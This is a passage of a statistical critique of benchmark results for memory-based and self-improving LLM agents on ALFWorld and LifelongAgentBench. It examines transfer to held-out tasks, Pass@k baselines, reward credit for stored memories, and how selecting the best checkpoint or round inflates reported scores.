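For two success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

SkillMAS succeeded on 78% of one hundred operating-system tasks and 63% of the next hundred. The drop is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 27.5. If the checkpoint were equally good on both kinds of task, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time.

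However, this calculation doesn't adjust for the fact that Pan and colleagues chose the 78 as the highest of five scores. If the relevant score is round 4's 75, the drop is 12 points, with an interval from −1 to 25. So the checkpoint probably did worse on the second hundred tasks, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The score could also drop without the gain from learning getting smaller. The gain on the second hundred tasks is 63 minus the number the seed system would have solved there. If the seed system had solved 62, as it did on the practice tasks, learning would have added one task. If the second hundred were harder and the seed system had solved only 47, learning would have added 16, as many as on the practice tasks.

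A seed score as low as 47 would be surprising if both sets of 100 tasks were drawn at random from the same pool, since two such scores would normally differ by about seven points. But "the next 100" suggests that Pan and colleagues took the tasks in order from a list, and the mix of tasks may change along the list. When Zheng and colleagues generated the benchmark, they made commands that had been rare so far more likely to appear in new tasks. If the tasks are still in the order they were generated, later ones may need different commands from earlier ones.

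Even if the tasks had been drawn at random, the best estimate of the gain on new tasks would be one point (63 minus 62), with a standard error of almost seven points and an interval from −12 to 14. A hundred tasks are too few to distinguish no transfer from substantial transfer when the comparison score comes from other tasks.

The seed system's score on the second hundred tasks is missing. Measuring it would take only a hundred more episodes, and differences in difficulty would cancel out because both versions would face the same tasks. Showing that the stored skills caused any improvement would also require a test with the skill library turned off.

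*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a control of this kind. Its agents wrote memories during 100 training tasks, then could read them but not add to them on 50 held-out tasks. Agents using various rules for what to keep solved 47 to 49 of the 50, while an agent without memory solved 39. Readers need that baseline to tell how much of the high score was due to memory.

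The 150-task score might have helped to interpret the 63%, but Pan and colleagues don't say how the 150 tasks overlap with the hundred practice tasks. If the hundred are part of the 150, and the checkpoint got the same results on them both times, then it solved 115 − 78 = 37 of the other 50. That is 74%, with a Wilson interval of about 60% to 84%, which is compatible with both 78% and 63%.

If the 150 tasks are separate from the hundred, the checkpoint solved 76.7% of one unpractised set and 63% of another. Lack of practice could not explain that difference, and the likely explanations would be harder tasks in the second set or luck. The list of task numbers would show whether the 150 are separate.

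### Replay in the 2025 experiments

Zheng and colleagues ran their own experiments when they released LifelongAgentBench in 2025, using mostly small models that are now old. Their replay method, which is much simpler than SkillMAS, puts complete records of the agent's most recent successes into the prompt, whether or not they resemble the new task.

On operating-system tasks, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43% without replay, 46% with one past success in the prompt, and 50% with either four or sixteen. It solved only 42% with 32 and 44% with 64. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant material and very long prompts. This seems plausible, since the record of a task about log files is little help with a task about user accounts.

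Results on database tasks were very different. The same model went from 19% without replay to 41% with one example and 78% with 64. But Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82% without examples to between 71% and 77% with every number of examples that Zheng and colleagues tried. A high starting score doesn't rule out a benefit from replay, though, since Llama-3.1-70B rose from 81% to 90%.

The small Llama model probably improved largely because the replayed examples showed it the required answer format. On the database tasks, an agent has to label each action in a fixed way and submit its final answer in a set pattern, and one reply in the wrong format fails the episode. A single successful record shows how to do this. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, solved 74% without any examples, so the tasks themselves are not beyond small models. Zheng and colleagues name format violations as a common kind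 of failure, but they don't report how the number of these failures changed with replay, which would test this explanation.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the replay experiments for *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* and averaged three runs of each. On operating-system tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 42.2% to a peak of 46.8% with four examples, then fell to 41.2% with 32. The rise is smaller than in the original experiment, but the score again falls with too many examples.

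Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern to Llama, which gained a lot from replay on database tasks and little on operating-system tasks. Qwen started at 41.2% on operating-system tasks, just below Llama, and reached 58.2% with sixteen examples. On database tasks, it started at 74.0% and gained nothing. The Llama results therefore don't show that shell tasks leave little room for learning from experience. How much an agent gains depends on what its backbone lacks at the start, much as the gain on ALFWorld depended on whether the seed system knew what "examine" means.

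### Two database results that don't match

Zheng and colleagues report Llama-3.1-8B's database results twice. One set is in their main results. The other comes from an experiment with what they call group self-consistency, in which the framework splits the examples into groups, queries the model once with each group and takes a vote. With only one group, this should amount to ordinary replay. The two sets of scores nevertheless differ, and the rerun by Yu and colleagues provides a third:

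| Examples in the prompt | Main results | Grouping experiment, one group | Rerun by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 16% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 41% | 51% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 73% | 63% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 75% | 61% | 69.0% |

If both original experiments used all 500 database tasks, the gap is more than three standard errors with four examples and more than four standard errors with sixteen. That calculation understates the role of luck, because early differences in what an agent stores can affect the rest of the run. But the settings must also have differed. With sixteen examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B ran out of memory in the main comparison of backbones but finished in the grouping experiment, where its prompts averaged almost 28,000 tokens. With four examples, it solved 35% of the tasks in one experiment and 13% in the other.

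Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference when they discuss these results. Possible causes include a different limit on prompt length, different hardware, a changed prompt or a smaller sample of tasks. They write that their framework gives the same results whenever the random seed is the same, so two runs with identical settings should have matched.

The discrepancy affects one of their conclusions. They credit grouping with a large improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on database tasks, from 61% with all sixteen examples in one prompt to 75% with sixteen groups of one. But in their main results, ordinary replay with sixteen examples also reached 75%. Compared with that score, grouping did not improve success, although it still kept each prompt much shorter.

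Two experiments by the same researchers, with the same model and nominally the same method, came out 10 to 14 points apart, which also gives a rough standard for judging SkillMAS's results. SkillMAS's scores on its two sets of a hundred tasks differ by 15 points, and it leads Traj-Bootstrap by less than seven. Pan and colleagues ran both methods themselves, which removes some sources of difference, but they did not repeat their runs.

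### Results from October 2026

*Learning What to Remember* (Lai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on these tasks. Its agents start with an empty memory and go through the operating-system tasks once, in a fixed order. An agent without memory attempts the same tasks in the same order, a comparison that SkillMAS lacks.

Lai and colleagues' method, TokenWorth, stores short patterns from successful shell commands, such as how to set permissions or create links. It does not store complete records because these contain paths, user names and process numbers that are of little use in other tasks. For a new task, it shortlists up to twelve memories with similar text and ranks them by similarity, how recently the agent used them and how the earlier tasks turned out. It then shows the model only the highest-ranked one.

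This ranking includes a usefulness score, which goes up by 0.25 when the agent succeeds with the memory in its prompt and down by 0.45 when it fails. The agent has to succeed about 64% of the time with a memory in its prompt for that memory to keep its score. As with the skill values in SkillMAS, a high score doesn't prove that the memory helped, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge this.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
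|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50.2% | 67.2% |
| Eight other memory methods | 46.8–54.6% | 66.0–70.2% |
| TokenWorth | 59.4% | 73.2% |

TokenWorth added 9.2 points with the older model and 6.0 with the newer one. Most of the other methods stayed within two points of the agent without memory, and several did worse. One of the other methods, Yu and colleagues' EvoSC, combines replay with written lessons from successes and failures and a small set of trained prompt parameters. In their own tests with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 59.4%, up from 41.2% for the agent without experience. In Lai and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 50.2%, the same as the agent without memory.

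The conditions probably explain much of this contrast. Lai and colleagues allowed the agent only 512 tokens of output per task, at most five turns and one retrieved memory. Lessons and skills that a method writes count towards the token limit, so methods that write a lot have less left for shell commands. TokenWorth needs no extra model calls, and its agents produced less than half as much output as the agents without memory, so part of its gain may come from finishing within the limit. Lai and colleagues don't report how many episodes reached the limit, and they make no claim about other token limits. A system like SkillMAS, with a manager, several workers and a step that writes skills, would be at a severe disadvantage under these rules.

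Still, these results give some idea of how much stored experience can add on first attempts at shell tasks. If learning had added a similar 6 to 9 points for SkillMAS on its second hundred tasks, the seed system would have solved 54 to 57 of them. That is 5 to 8 fewer than the seed system solved on the first hundred, a difference that chance alone would often produce between two random batches. The 63% is therefore equally compatible with a transfer gain as large as TokenWorth's and with no gain at all.

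## MemRL and LifeSkill: repeated attempts compared with new tasks

Pan and colleagues report no seed-system score for the operating-system tasks that SkillMAS had not practised, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do report a baseline for MemRL, another agent with a fixed backbone. In *MemRL*, they tested the agent with and without memory on held-out tasks from both ALFWorld and LifelongAgentBench. For the tasks it practised, they also report its success rate in the last of ten rounds and its cumulative success rate, which is the share of tasks it solved in at least one round. The cumulative rate tends to be the highest of these results and is the weakest evidence of learning.

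### How MemRL chooses a memory

For each past episode, MemRL stores an intent, an experience and a utility. The intent is a numerical encoding of the task description, which lets the system measure how similar two tasks are. The experience is text. After a success, it consists of the full record and a script of three to five steps. After a failure, it includes a short reflection on what went wrong. The utility, Q, tracks how episodes turned out when the agent had this memory in its prompt.

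For a new ALFWorld task, the system first finds up to five memories whose similarity to the task is above 0.62. It then ranks them by

score = (1 − λ) · z(similarity) + λ · z(Q)

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and λ is 0.5. The three highest-ranked memories go into the prompt.

Suppose the task is to put a hot mug on the coffee table, and three memories pass the first filter (the numbers are made up):

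| Memory | Similarity | Q | z(similarity) | z(Q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a mug, put it in a cabinet | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Heat a potato, put it on a table | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Put a mug on a desk | 0.70 | 0.40 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.61 |

The mug-heating memory would come first on similarity alone, but the potato memory ranks above it because it has better past results. A memory about lamps with a similarity of 0.40 would not make the list, however high its Q.

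After the episode, the system updates every memory that was in the prompt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α is 0.3. If the agent succeeds (r = 1), the potato memory's Q rises from 0.70 to 0.79. If it fails (r = 0), Q drops to 0.49. New memories start at 0, so one lucky success raises a memory's Q only to 0.30, and three in a row raise it to 0.66. This rule raises values more slowly than SkillMAS, where one success gives a skill the maximum value.

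### Ten chances at the same task

Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time and learns nothing. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Cumulative success can only rise or stay level between rounds, so a rising curve is no evidence of learning.

*Hippo* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four websites from WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks. The model succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts.

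The Pass@k baseline measures this effect. An agent without memory makes k attempts at each task, and the task counts as solved if any attempt passes. Pass@10 is therefore the right comparison for cumulative success over ten rounds, because both agents get ten chances. Zhang and colleagues report it alongside MemP, an earlier memory system that retrieves by similarity alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the backbone, their results over ten rounds were:

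| Method | ALFWorld, last round / cumulative | Operating system, last round / cumulative | Database, last round / cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, one attempt | 27.8% / – | 67.4% / – | 86.0% / – |
| Pass@10 | – / 46.2% | – / 75.6% | – / 92.8% |
| MemP | 29.9% / 41.3% | 73.6% / 74.2% | 96.0% / 96.6% |
| MemRL | 44.0% / 68.0% | 78.8% / 80.4% | 96.0% / 97.2% |

These are scores on the adaptation sets: ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks and all 500 tasks in each of the two LifelongAgentBench environments.

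On operating-system tasks, MemRL's cumulative success is 6.2 points higher than MemP's. But MemP did slightly worse than ten plain attempts (Pass@10), and MemRL beat Pass@10 by only 4.8 points, or 24 of 500 tasks. MemRL's lead over Pass@10 is 4.4 points on database tasks and 21.8 points on ALFWorld, where it is far too large for extra attempts alone to explain.

Zhang and colleagues also report that MemRL beat MemP by 6.2 points on ALFWorld, with cumulative success of 98.1% compared with 91.9%. These figures come from the February revision of their paper, which uses GPT-5-mini for the main ALFWorld experiments. The difference is hard to interpret this close to 100%, because even an agent that learns nothing may solve nearly every task at least once.

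On operating-system tasks, pass@10 was 75.6%, only modestly better than the 67.4% for a single attempt. If every task had the same 67.4% chance of success, ten independent attempts would solve practically all of them. The agent instead seems to solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. For example, both figures would fit if it always solved 65% of the tasks, solved another 12% on one attempt in five, and never solved the remaining 23%.

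Pass@10 is still not a perfect control. Zhang and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for these benchmarks, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, and they list no separate setting for Pass@10. MemRL's prompt changes between rounds as its memories change, so its attempts may vary more than those in Pass@10 even if the memories are useless. Ten attempts with randomly chosen memories would control for this variation better.

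*The Compliance Trap* (2026) uses a cleaner design on 231 long tasks, giving the agent a second attempt if the first fails. Qwen3.5-27B solved 22.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. With a second attempt, it solved 25.1% without memory and 53.7% with helpful memory in the prompt. Both of these results include a second attempt, so the difference of almost 29 points comes from the memory.

### Tasks solved once and then failed

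MemRL solved 68.0% of the ALFWorld tasks at least once, but only 44.0% in the last round. The remaining 24% of all tasks were ones it had solved earlier but failed in the last round, and they make up more than a third of the tasks it ever solved. The last-round rate is therefore more relevant to someone who wants the agent to do a chore now.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, found an even larger gap when they tested MemRL with a newer backbone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

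| Method | Operating system, last round / cumulative | Database, last round / cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, one attempt | 64.6% / – | 55.0% / – |
| Pass@10 | – / 75.6% | – / 90.6% |
| MemP | 76.8% / 79.6% | 63.1% / 94.2% |
| MemRL | 80.8% / 82.0% | 63.2% / 93.4% |
| RoMeRL | 82.4% / 83.8% | 68.0% / 95.2% |

Ten attempts alone raised the plain model's success rate on database tasks from 55.0% to 90.6%. MemRL's cumulative success rate was 93.4%, only 2.8 percentage points higher, and the agent still failed more than a third of the tasks in its last round. MemRL's cumulative success rate on these tasks was also no higher than MemP's.

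Success in the last round is a fairer measure because it counts only one attempt at each task. With both backbones, MemRL did better on operating-system tasks in one attempt with memory than the plain model did in ten without it, so the memory clearly helps on these tasks.

But after nine earlier rounds, the agent may be retrieving what it wrote about the same task. Zhang and colleagues give six examples of useful memories from failed operating-system episodes, and in three of them the agent uses the memory on the task it came from. One task is to change a debug setting in a file and add a line after it. The agent added the line twice on its first attempt and stored a reflection warning against this. The advice is good, but the agent's success with it on the same task doesn't show that it helps with others.

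On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, MemRL raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 35.7% to 57.0%, a bigger gain than on the operating-system tasks. Because the questions have so little in common, Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to memorising solutions to particular questions through repeated exposure.

### Held-out tasks with the memory frozen

For their transfer test, Zhang and colleagues let the agent learn on one set of tasks, froze its memory and ran it on others. MemTensor's *MemRL*, the code release, gives the sizes of the LifelongAgentBench sets: 350 adaptation and 150 held-out tasks for operating systems, and 361 and 139 for databases. With these sizes, we can turn the reported percentages for GPT-4o-mini into numbers of tasks:

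| Method | ALFWorld, of 140 | Operating system, of 150 | Database, of 139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44 (31.4%) | 101 (67.3%) | 117 (84.1%) |
| MemP | 44 (31.4%) | 108 (72.0%) | 129 (92.8%) |
| MemRL | 64 (45.7%) | 112 (74.6%) | 131 (94.2%) |

MemRL solved 20 more ALFWorld tasks, 11 more operating-system tasks and 14 more database tasks than the agent without memory. The database gain is hard to attribute to luck. Even in the least favourable case, where adding memory turned 22 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The least favourable p-value is about 0.07 for ALFWorld and about 0.3 for operating systems, although the most favourable case for operating systems would give 0.001.

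The gains on held-out tasks are also close to those on practised tasks. On ALFWorld, memory added 16 points in the last round of practice and 14 on held-out tasks. On database tasks it added 10 points on both, and on operating-system tasks it added 11 in the last round and 7 on held-out tasks. Most of what MemRL learned therefore seems to carry over to tasks it had not attempted. These held-out results are much better evidence of transfer than cumulative success could be.

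The 140 held-out ALFWorld tasks that Zhang and colleagues call "unseen tasks" are the benchmark's seen split, so their rooms also appear in training. The operating-system tasks come from a random split, which can put near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets. In two of the 500 tasks, for instance, the agent must edit the SSH configuration to use port 2222, disable root login and allow two sessions.

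The authors may also have chosen which round to report by its held-out score, since their January version calls the reported scores "best validation results". An agent without memory has no rounds to choose from, so this choice would favour the memory systems.

MemRL's lead over MemP on held-out tasks is less certain than its lead over no memory. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 2.6 points on operating-system tasks, which is four tasks. Even if MemRL solved everything MemP solved and four more, the p-value would be 0.125. On ALFWorld they report a lead of 5.8 points, or eight tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, MemRL solved 67 tasks and MemP 59 in the January version, compared with 64 and 44 in the February results. MemP's score fell by fifteen tasks between versions, almost twice the reported lead.

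MemP did far better in its original paper. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a memory combining full records and general scripts raised GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld's "test" tasks from 42.1% to 77.9%. These percentages correspond to 59 and 109 of 140 tasks, so this was probably the seen split too. But Fang and colleagues built the memory from known good solutions in the training data. In the MemRL experiments, MemP presumably had to learn from the attempts of GPT-4o-mini, which solved fewer than a third of the tasks. MemRL's lead there is weak evidence of how it would compare with a memory of good solutions.

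### When an empty memory gets a high value

MemRL gives every memory in the prompt the same reward, whether or not it contributed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite a correlation of 0.86 between Q and success as evidence that Q identifies useful memories. Some correlation is inevitable because Q is a moving average of successes and failures.

An agent should choose memories by how much they change the chance of success but, as in SkillMAS, a memory can have a high Q value just because it appears in easy episodes. If the agent solves those tasks 90% of the time anyway, the memory's Q value will approach 0.9, while that of a memory that raises the success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 60% will settle around 0.6. MemRL compares only memories of similar tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

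Yang and colleagues call the harmful version of this the memory-reward trap, in which a memory contributes nothing or does damage but looks good because of the episodes in which it appears. More data makes the estimate of Q more precise but doesn't correct the error, because Q estimates the wrong quantity.

They tested this on operating-system tasks by deleting the action or advice in 10% of the memories from the first round. They kept the titles so the system could still retrieve these memories.

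| Method | Success in round 10 | Positive updates per emptied memory | Emptied memories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with more exploration | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

MemRL rewarded an empty memory 3.7 times on average. New memories start with a Q of 0.5 in these experiments, so four successes in a row would raise an empty one to 0.88. Trying rarely used memories more often, a standard way to improve estimates, nearly doubled the number of undeserved rewards.

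The effect on success was small, however. MemRL scored 80.8% in the main experiment, so if the settings were otherwise the same, the emptied memories lowered its score by 1.6 points, or eight tasks. Most of the other memories in the prompt were presumably still sound, and the model could ignore an empty one. Misleading advice might do more harm than missing advice, but this experiment didn't test that.

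RoMeRL reduces the problem by keeping at most four memories per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most useful failure and the latest failure. Replacing old records with new ones removed most of the emptied memories within three rounds. This design suits tasks that recur. On ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues tested it only on the 3,553 training tasks, so those results don't show how well it performs on held-out tasks.

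### LifeSkill and a stream of new tasks

LifelongAgentBench's original design has the agent make a single pass over a sequence of tasks. If the score counts only first attempts, practice on the same task cannot explain a learning agent's lead over a version without learning. MemRL's first round is also a single pass. On operating-system tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that learned utilities made little difference at first and that their advantage grew over later rounds, when the tasks were no longer new.

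In *Learning While Acting*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed their agent, LifeSkill, for such a stream. Unlike MemRL and SkillMAS, LifeSkill changes the weights of its backbone during deployment. It uses two copies of a model, one to attempt tasks and one to write skills. Tasks arrive in small groups, and the agent trains on each group before it gets the next.

In one database task, the agent had to find the years in which the number of fiction books exceeded 5 but was below 10. Its first query used "BETWEEN 5 AND 9", which wrongly includes 5. The skill writer turned this failure into advice to translate such wording into strict inequalities. With this advice in the prompt, the agent wrote "> 5" and "< 10" and passed.

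To train the skill writer, LifeSkill generates several candidate skills for a failed task and makes several attempts with each. Four of each worked best. A skill's reward R is the share of its attempts that pass, and training uses its advantage over the other candidates:

A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

If one skill leads to three successes in four attempts and each of the other three leads to one in four, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. This improves on MemRL's Q because all candidates face the same task, so a skill gets no credit for being used on an easy task.

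LifeSkill then removes the skill from the prompts of the successful attempts and trains the acting model to produce the same actions from the task description alone. Later tasks need no stored text, so there is no library that grows or can be turned off.

The backbone in the main experiments was Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
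| Plain model | 16% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Best average without training (group self-consistency) | 63% | 49% | 36% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes | 70% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| LifeSkill | 82% | 64% | 32% | 59% |

The reported 7-point gain is the difference between the last two averages. LifeSkill led by 12 points on database tasks and 13 on operating-system tasks, but trailed by 3 on knowledge-graph tasks. Mao and colleagues suggest that knowledge-graph episodes are longer and so give LifeSkill too few successes to learn from. With Qwen2.5-7B, LifeSkill led in all three environments. On database tasks, it gained only 9 points over the plain model, compared with 66 for Llama, because the plain Qwen model already scored 74%.

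The ablations, in which Mao and colleagues removed one component at a time, suggest that writing skills matters more than moving them into the weights:

| Version | Database | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Full LifeSkill | 82% | 64% |
| Another model judges the skills | 70% | 62% |
| No skill writer | 64% | 53% |
| No transfer of successful behaviour into the weights | 79% | 60% |

Leaving out the transfer into the weights lowered scores by only 3 to 4 points. Task order matters about as much. Across three orders, LifeSkill's scores had standard deviations of 4.4 points on database tasks and 5.6 on operating-system tasks.

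It is also unclear what the scores in the last row of the table include. As Mao and colleagues describe it, this version never changes the acting model's weights and doesn't carry skills over to later tasks. Its first attempts should therefore succeed about as often as the plain model's, which succeed on 16% of database tasks. Yet it scored 79%. Either this version trained the acting model in some other way, or the scores include second attempts made with a skill written for that same task.

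The second explanation seems more likely, because Mao and colleagues write that retries "improve current-window performance". The score would then combine learning from earlier tasks with extra attempts at the current one, and a fair control would give the plain model the same number of attempts. LifeSkill makes up to sixteen training attempts at a failed task, in addition to the first attempt and the retry. If any of those also counted toward the score, Pass@10 would be too weak a control.

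A separate test offers some evidence that the weights did improve. After the stream, Mao and colleagues ran the agent again on earlier tasks, and it solved 70.8% of the database tasks and 55.2% of the operating-system tasks. If these were single attempts without a skill in the prompt, the model had learned a great deal, though it had again practised these tasks. All of this test's scores in those two environments match whole numbers of tasks out of 96, which suggests that the stream had about a hundred tasks per environment instead of the benchmark's 500. On a hundred tasks, a 64% success rate has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

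Scoring the agent's first attempt at each task separately from its retries would show how much LifeSkill learned that helps with new tasks. The agent already makes these first attempts, so reporting their scores would require no further experiments.

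## Choosing which version of the agent to report

When an agent learns over several rounds, its developers have several versions to choose from. Zhang and colleagues may have chosen which round of MemRL to report by its score on held-out tasks, while Pan and colleagues chose the SkillMAS round that scored highest on practised tasks. Choosing by score is reasonable, because developers want to deploy a version that works well. But the highest score is partly luck, and whether that luck affects the published result depends on which tasks the developers used to choose.

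### Three ways to choose

Developers can choose the version that scored best on the adaptation tasks and then test only that version, once, on held-out tasks. The choice inflates the adaptation score, which practice has already raised, but not the held-out score. A version may have scored best because the model happened to look in the right drawer a few times, and it is no more likely than the other versions to be lucky on tasks that played no part in the choice. If the developers instead test three versions on the held-out tasks and report the best, they have used those tasks to choose, which inflates the held-out score too.

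The held-out score is then a fair estimate for the chosen checkpoint, but it may be a poor guide to what the method usually produces. Suppose the developers repeat the learning process ten times and keep the checkpoint with the highest adaptation score. Someone who runs the method once will probably get a worse one. Even if the developers ran the process only once, a single checkpoint can't show how much results vary between runs.

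Choosing a checkpoint on a separate validation set keeps the held-out score just as fair as choosing on the adaptation tasks, and it tends to lead to a better choice because the agent has not practised the validation tasks. For example, one checkpoint might have memorised where things are, so that it solves 68 of 70 adaptation tasks but only 75% of new ones. Another might have learned general procedures and solve 64 of the 70 and 88% of new ones. Developers who choose on the adaptation tasks will pick the first checkpoint, and their held-out test will correctly report 75%. With a validation set, they would probably pick the second.

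*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) uses a validation set in this way. Its system edits an agent's prompts, skills, tools and control code after each small batch of training tasks. It keeps an edit only if success improves on the current batch without falling on recent ones, and it rejects edits that copy material from failed training tasks. Each version that meets these conditions goes into a pool. After going through all the training tasks, the system scores the pool on the validation set and continues from the best version. Jiang and colleagues use the test set only for the final score. They did not run the system on ALFWorld, but the procedure would work there too.

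Makers can also choose on the very tasks that produce the reported score, and then the reported score itself is too high.

| Tasks used to choose | Score that the choice inflates | Fair score for the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation tasks | Adaptation score | Held-out score |
| Separate validation set | Validation score | Held-out score |
| Evaluation tasks | Reported score | None |

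This practice dates from the original ALFWorld paper. Shridhar and colleagues trained eight versions of their agent with different random seeds, and for each task type they selected the version with the best text-game score. They did so separately for the seen and unseen splits, so the two scores for a task type can come from different versions. Selecting this way could inflate scores substantially for task types with few tasks. If eight versions each had a true success rate of 50% and every outcome were independent, the best of them would score about 67% on the 17 Pick Two & Place tasks. The selection had less effect on the paper's main results, which come from the visual simulator, because Shridhar and colleagues did not select versions by their visual scores.

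### The best of five equal versions

Suppose five versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 90%, and each attempts 70 tasks. Each version solves 63 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of sqrt(70 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.5 tasks. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected best score ≈ 63 + 1.16 × 2.5 ≈ 65.9

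The exact binomial calculation gives 65.8. The expected best grows slowly with the number of versions, from 64.4 with two to 66.6 with ten and 67.2 with twenty.

SkillMAS's best round scored 66 of 70. Its five rounds after the first update averaged 62.8, or 89.7%, so the example fits it closely. The best of five equally good versions would score 66 or more 58% of the time, so the round scores give no reason to think that the fifth round produced a better agent than the first. They do show that learning helped, because an agent with a 90% success rate would be very unlikely to score as low as the seed system's 54.

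The excess is about three tasks. If Pan and colleagues had carried the 66 over into their headline result, the excess would have added about two percentage points, which is more than SkillMAS's lead over Traj-Bootstrap but a small part of its 18-point gain over the seed system. But they ran the chosen checkpoint again on the full set of 134 tasks, so lucky successes in the earlier attempts don't count toward that result. If the 70 tasks are among the 134, the checkpoint could still suit those tasks better than others, and running it again wouldn't reveal that.

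The figure of 65.9 probably overstates the effect. The binomial calculation treats every attempt as an independent draw with a 90% chance of success, but SkillMAS attempted the same 70 tasks in every round. If task i has its own chance of success pᵢ, the variance of the score between repeated runs is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which is largest when all the chances are equal. An agent might always solve 58 of the tasks, never solve 2, and have an even chance on the other 10. It would still average 63, but the standard deviation would be only 1.6 tasks, and the expected best of five would be 64.8.

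Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured this noise by running the same checkpoints many times on 67 ALFWorld tasks. Repeated scores had standard deviations of 2.7 points for a method that solved 87% of the tasks on average and 2.0 points for one that solved 94%, compared with 4.1 and 2.9 from the binomial formula. If SkillMAS's noise was also about two-thirds of the binomial value, the expected best score of five equally good versions is about 65, and the best score would be 66 or more roughly 30% of the time. This makes a small real improvement in round 5 a little more plausible, but luck could still easily explain the score.

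The same effect appears in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), which followed agents through up to ten rounds of skill revision. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 49 questions about US Treasury documents eight times with an unchanged skill. It got between 35 and 41 right, averaging 37.4. If these had been eight successive versions, the best would have seemed more than seven percentage points better than the average. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the skill files byte for byte and counting a new best only if the file had changed. This check catches only agents that haven't changed at all, because a file with one reworded sentence would still count as changed.

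### Traj-Bootstrap and its five databases

Plain Traj-Bootstrap, which stores every successful episode, raised success on ALFWorld from 73% to 89%. Sarukkai and colleagues raised it to 91% by also selecting among whole databases of episodes, and to 93% by selecting among individual episodes as well.

For the first kind, five copies of the agent attempt the same training tasks, and each builds its own database. After 10 tasks, the program replaces the database whose agent has succeeded least often with a copy of the one whose agent has succeeded most often. It repeats this after 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and so on, counting only the tasks since the previous replacement.

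Luck mostly decides the early comparisons. Over 10 tasks, an agent with an 80% success rate has a standard error of almost 13 points, so the program can easily discard a good database. The comparison after 2,560 tasks uses the latest 1,280, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point. The scores also measure first attempts at new tasks, because an agent attempts each task before it can store an episode from it. In this respect they are better for choosing a version than SkillMAS's round scores, which came from the same 70 tasks every time.

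A weak database can still contain good episodes, and a successful episode can include bad decisions that the agent shouldn't imitate. The second kind of selection therefore gives every stored episode a value:

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks in which the agent retrieved the episode. For task i, oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times it retrieved the episode during the task. An episode that the agent retrieved four times in a task it solved and once in a task it failed has a value of 4/5. For each training task, the program keeps the successful episode with the highest value across all five databases.

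Easy tasks can inflate these values, as in SkillMAS and MemRL, but this matters less here because the program compares only episodes of the same training task. If two records both describe heating a mug, an agent is likely to retrieve them in similar situations, so easy tasks should raise both values by a similar amount.

Both kinds of selection use only results from training tasks, so neither inflates the resulting database's test score. The 93% is an average over five runs, so it describes a typical run, which the score of one selected checkpoint cannot do. If the ±3-point spread between runs is a standard deviation, the best of five such runs would score about 96.5% on average.

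The headline score of 93% still reflects a little selection, because it is the highest of the test scores for three versions of the method. If all three versions vary as much as the best one, each five-run average would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the highest of three equally good versions would come out about one point too high. This could account for much of the difference between 91% and 93%, but little of the rise from 73%. The two kinds of selection also require five times as many model calls during training, although the agent uses the same amount of compute at test time.

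### PACE and the decision to keep a change

Many self-improving agents require a choice between versions in every round as well as at the end. The system proposes a change to a prompt or skill, tries it on a small set of tasks and keeps it if the score goes up, a procedure often called greedy acceptance. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) treats each of these decisions as a statistical test and argues that greedy acceptance amounts to running hundreds of uncorrected tests on the same data.

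Suppose a change makes the agent neither better nor worse, and the old and new versions get different results on ten tasks. For each of these tasks, there is an even chance that the new version is the one that succeeds. It therefore has a 38% chance of succeeding on at least six and getting the higher score. Over twenty rounds of such changes, greedy acceptance would keep about seven or eight.

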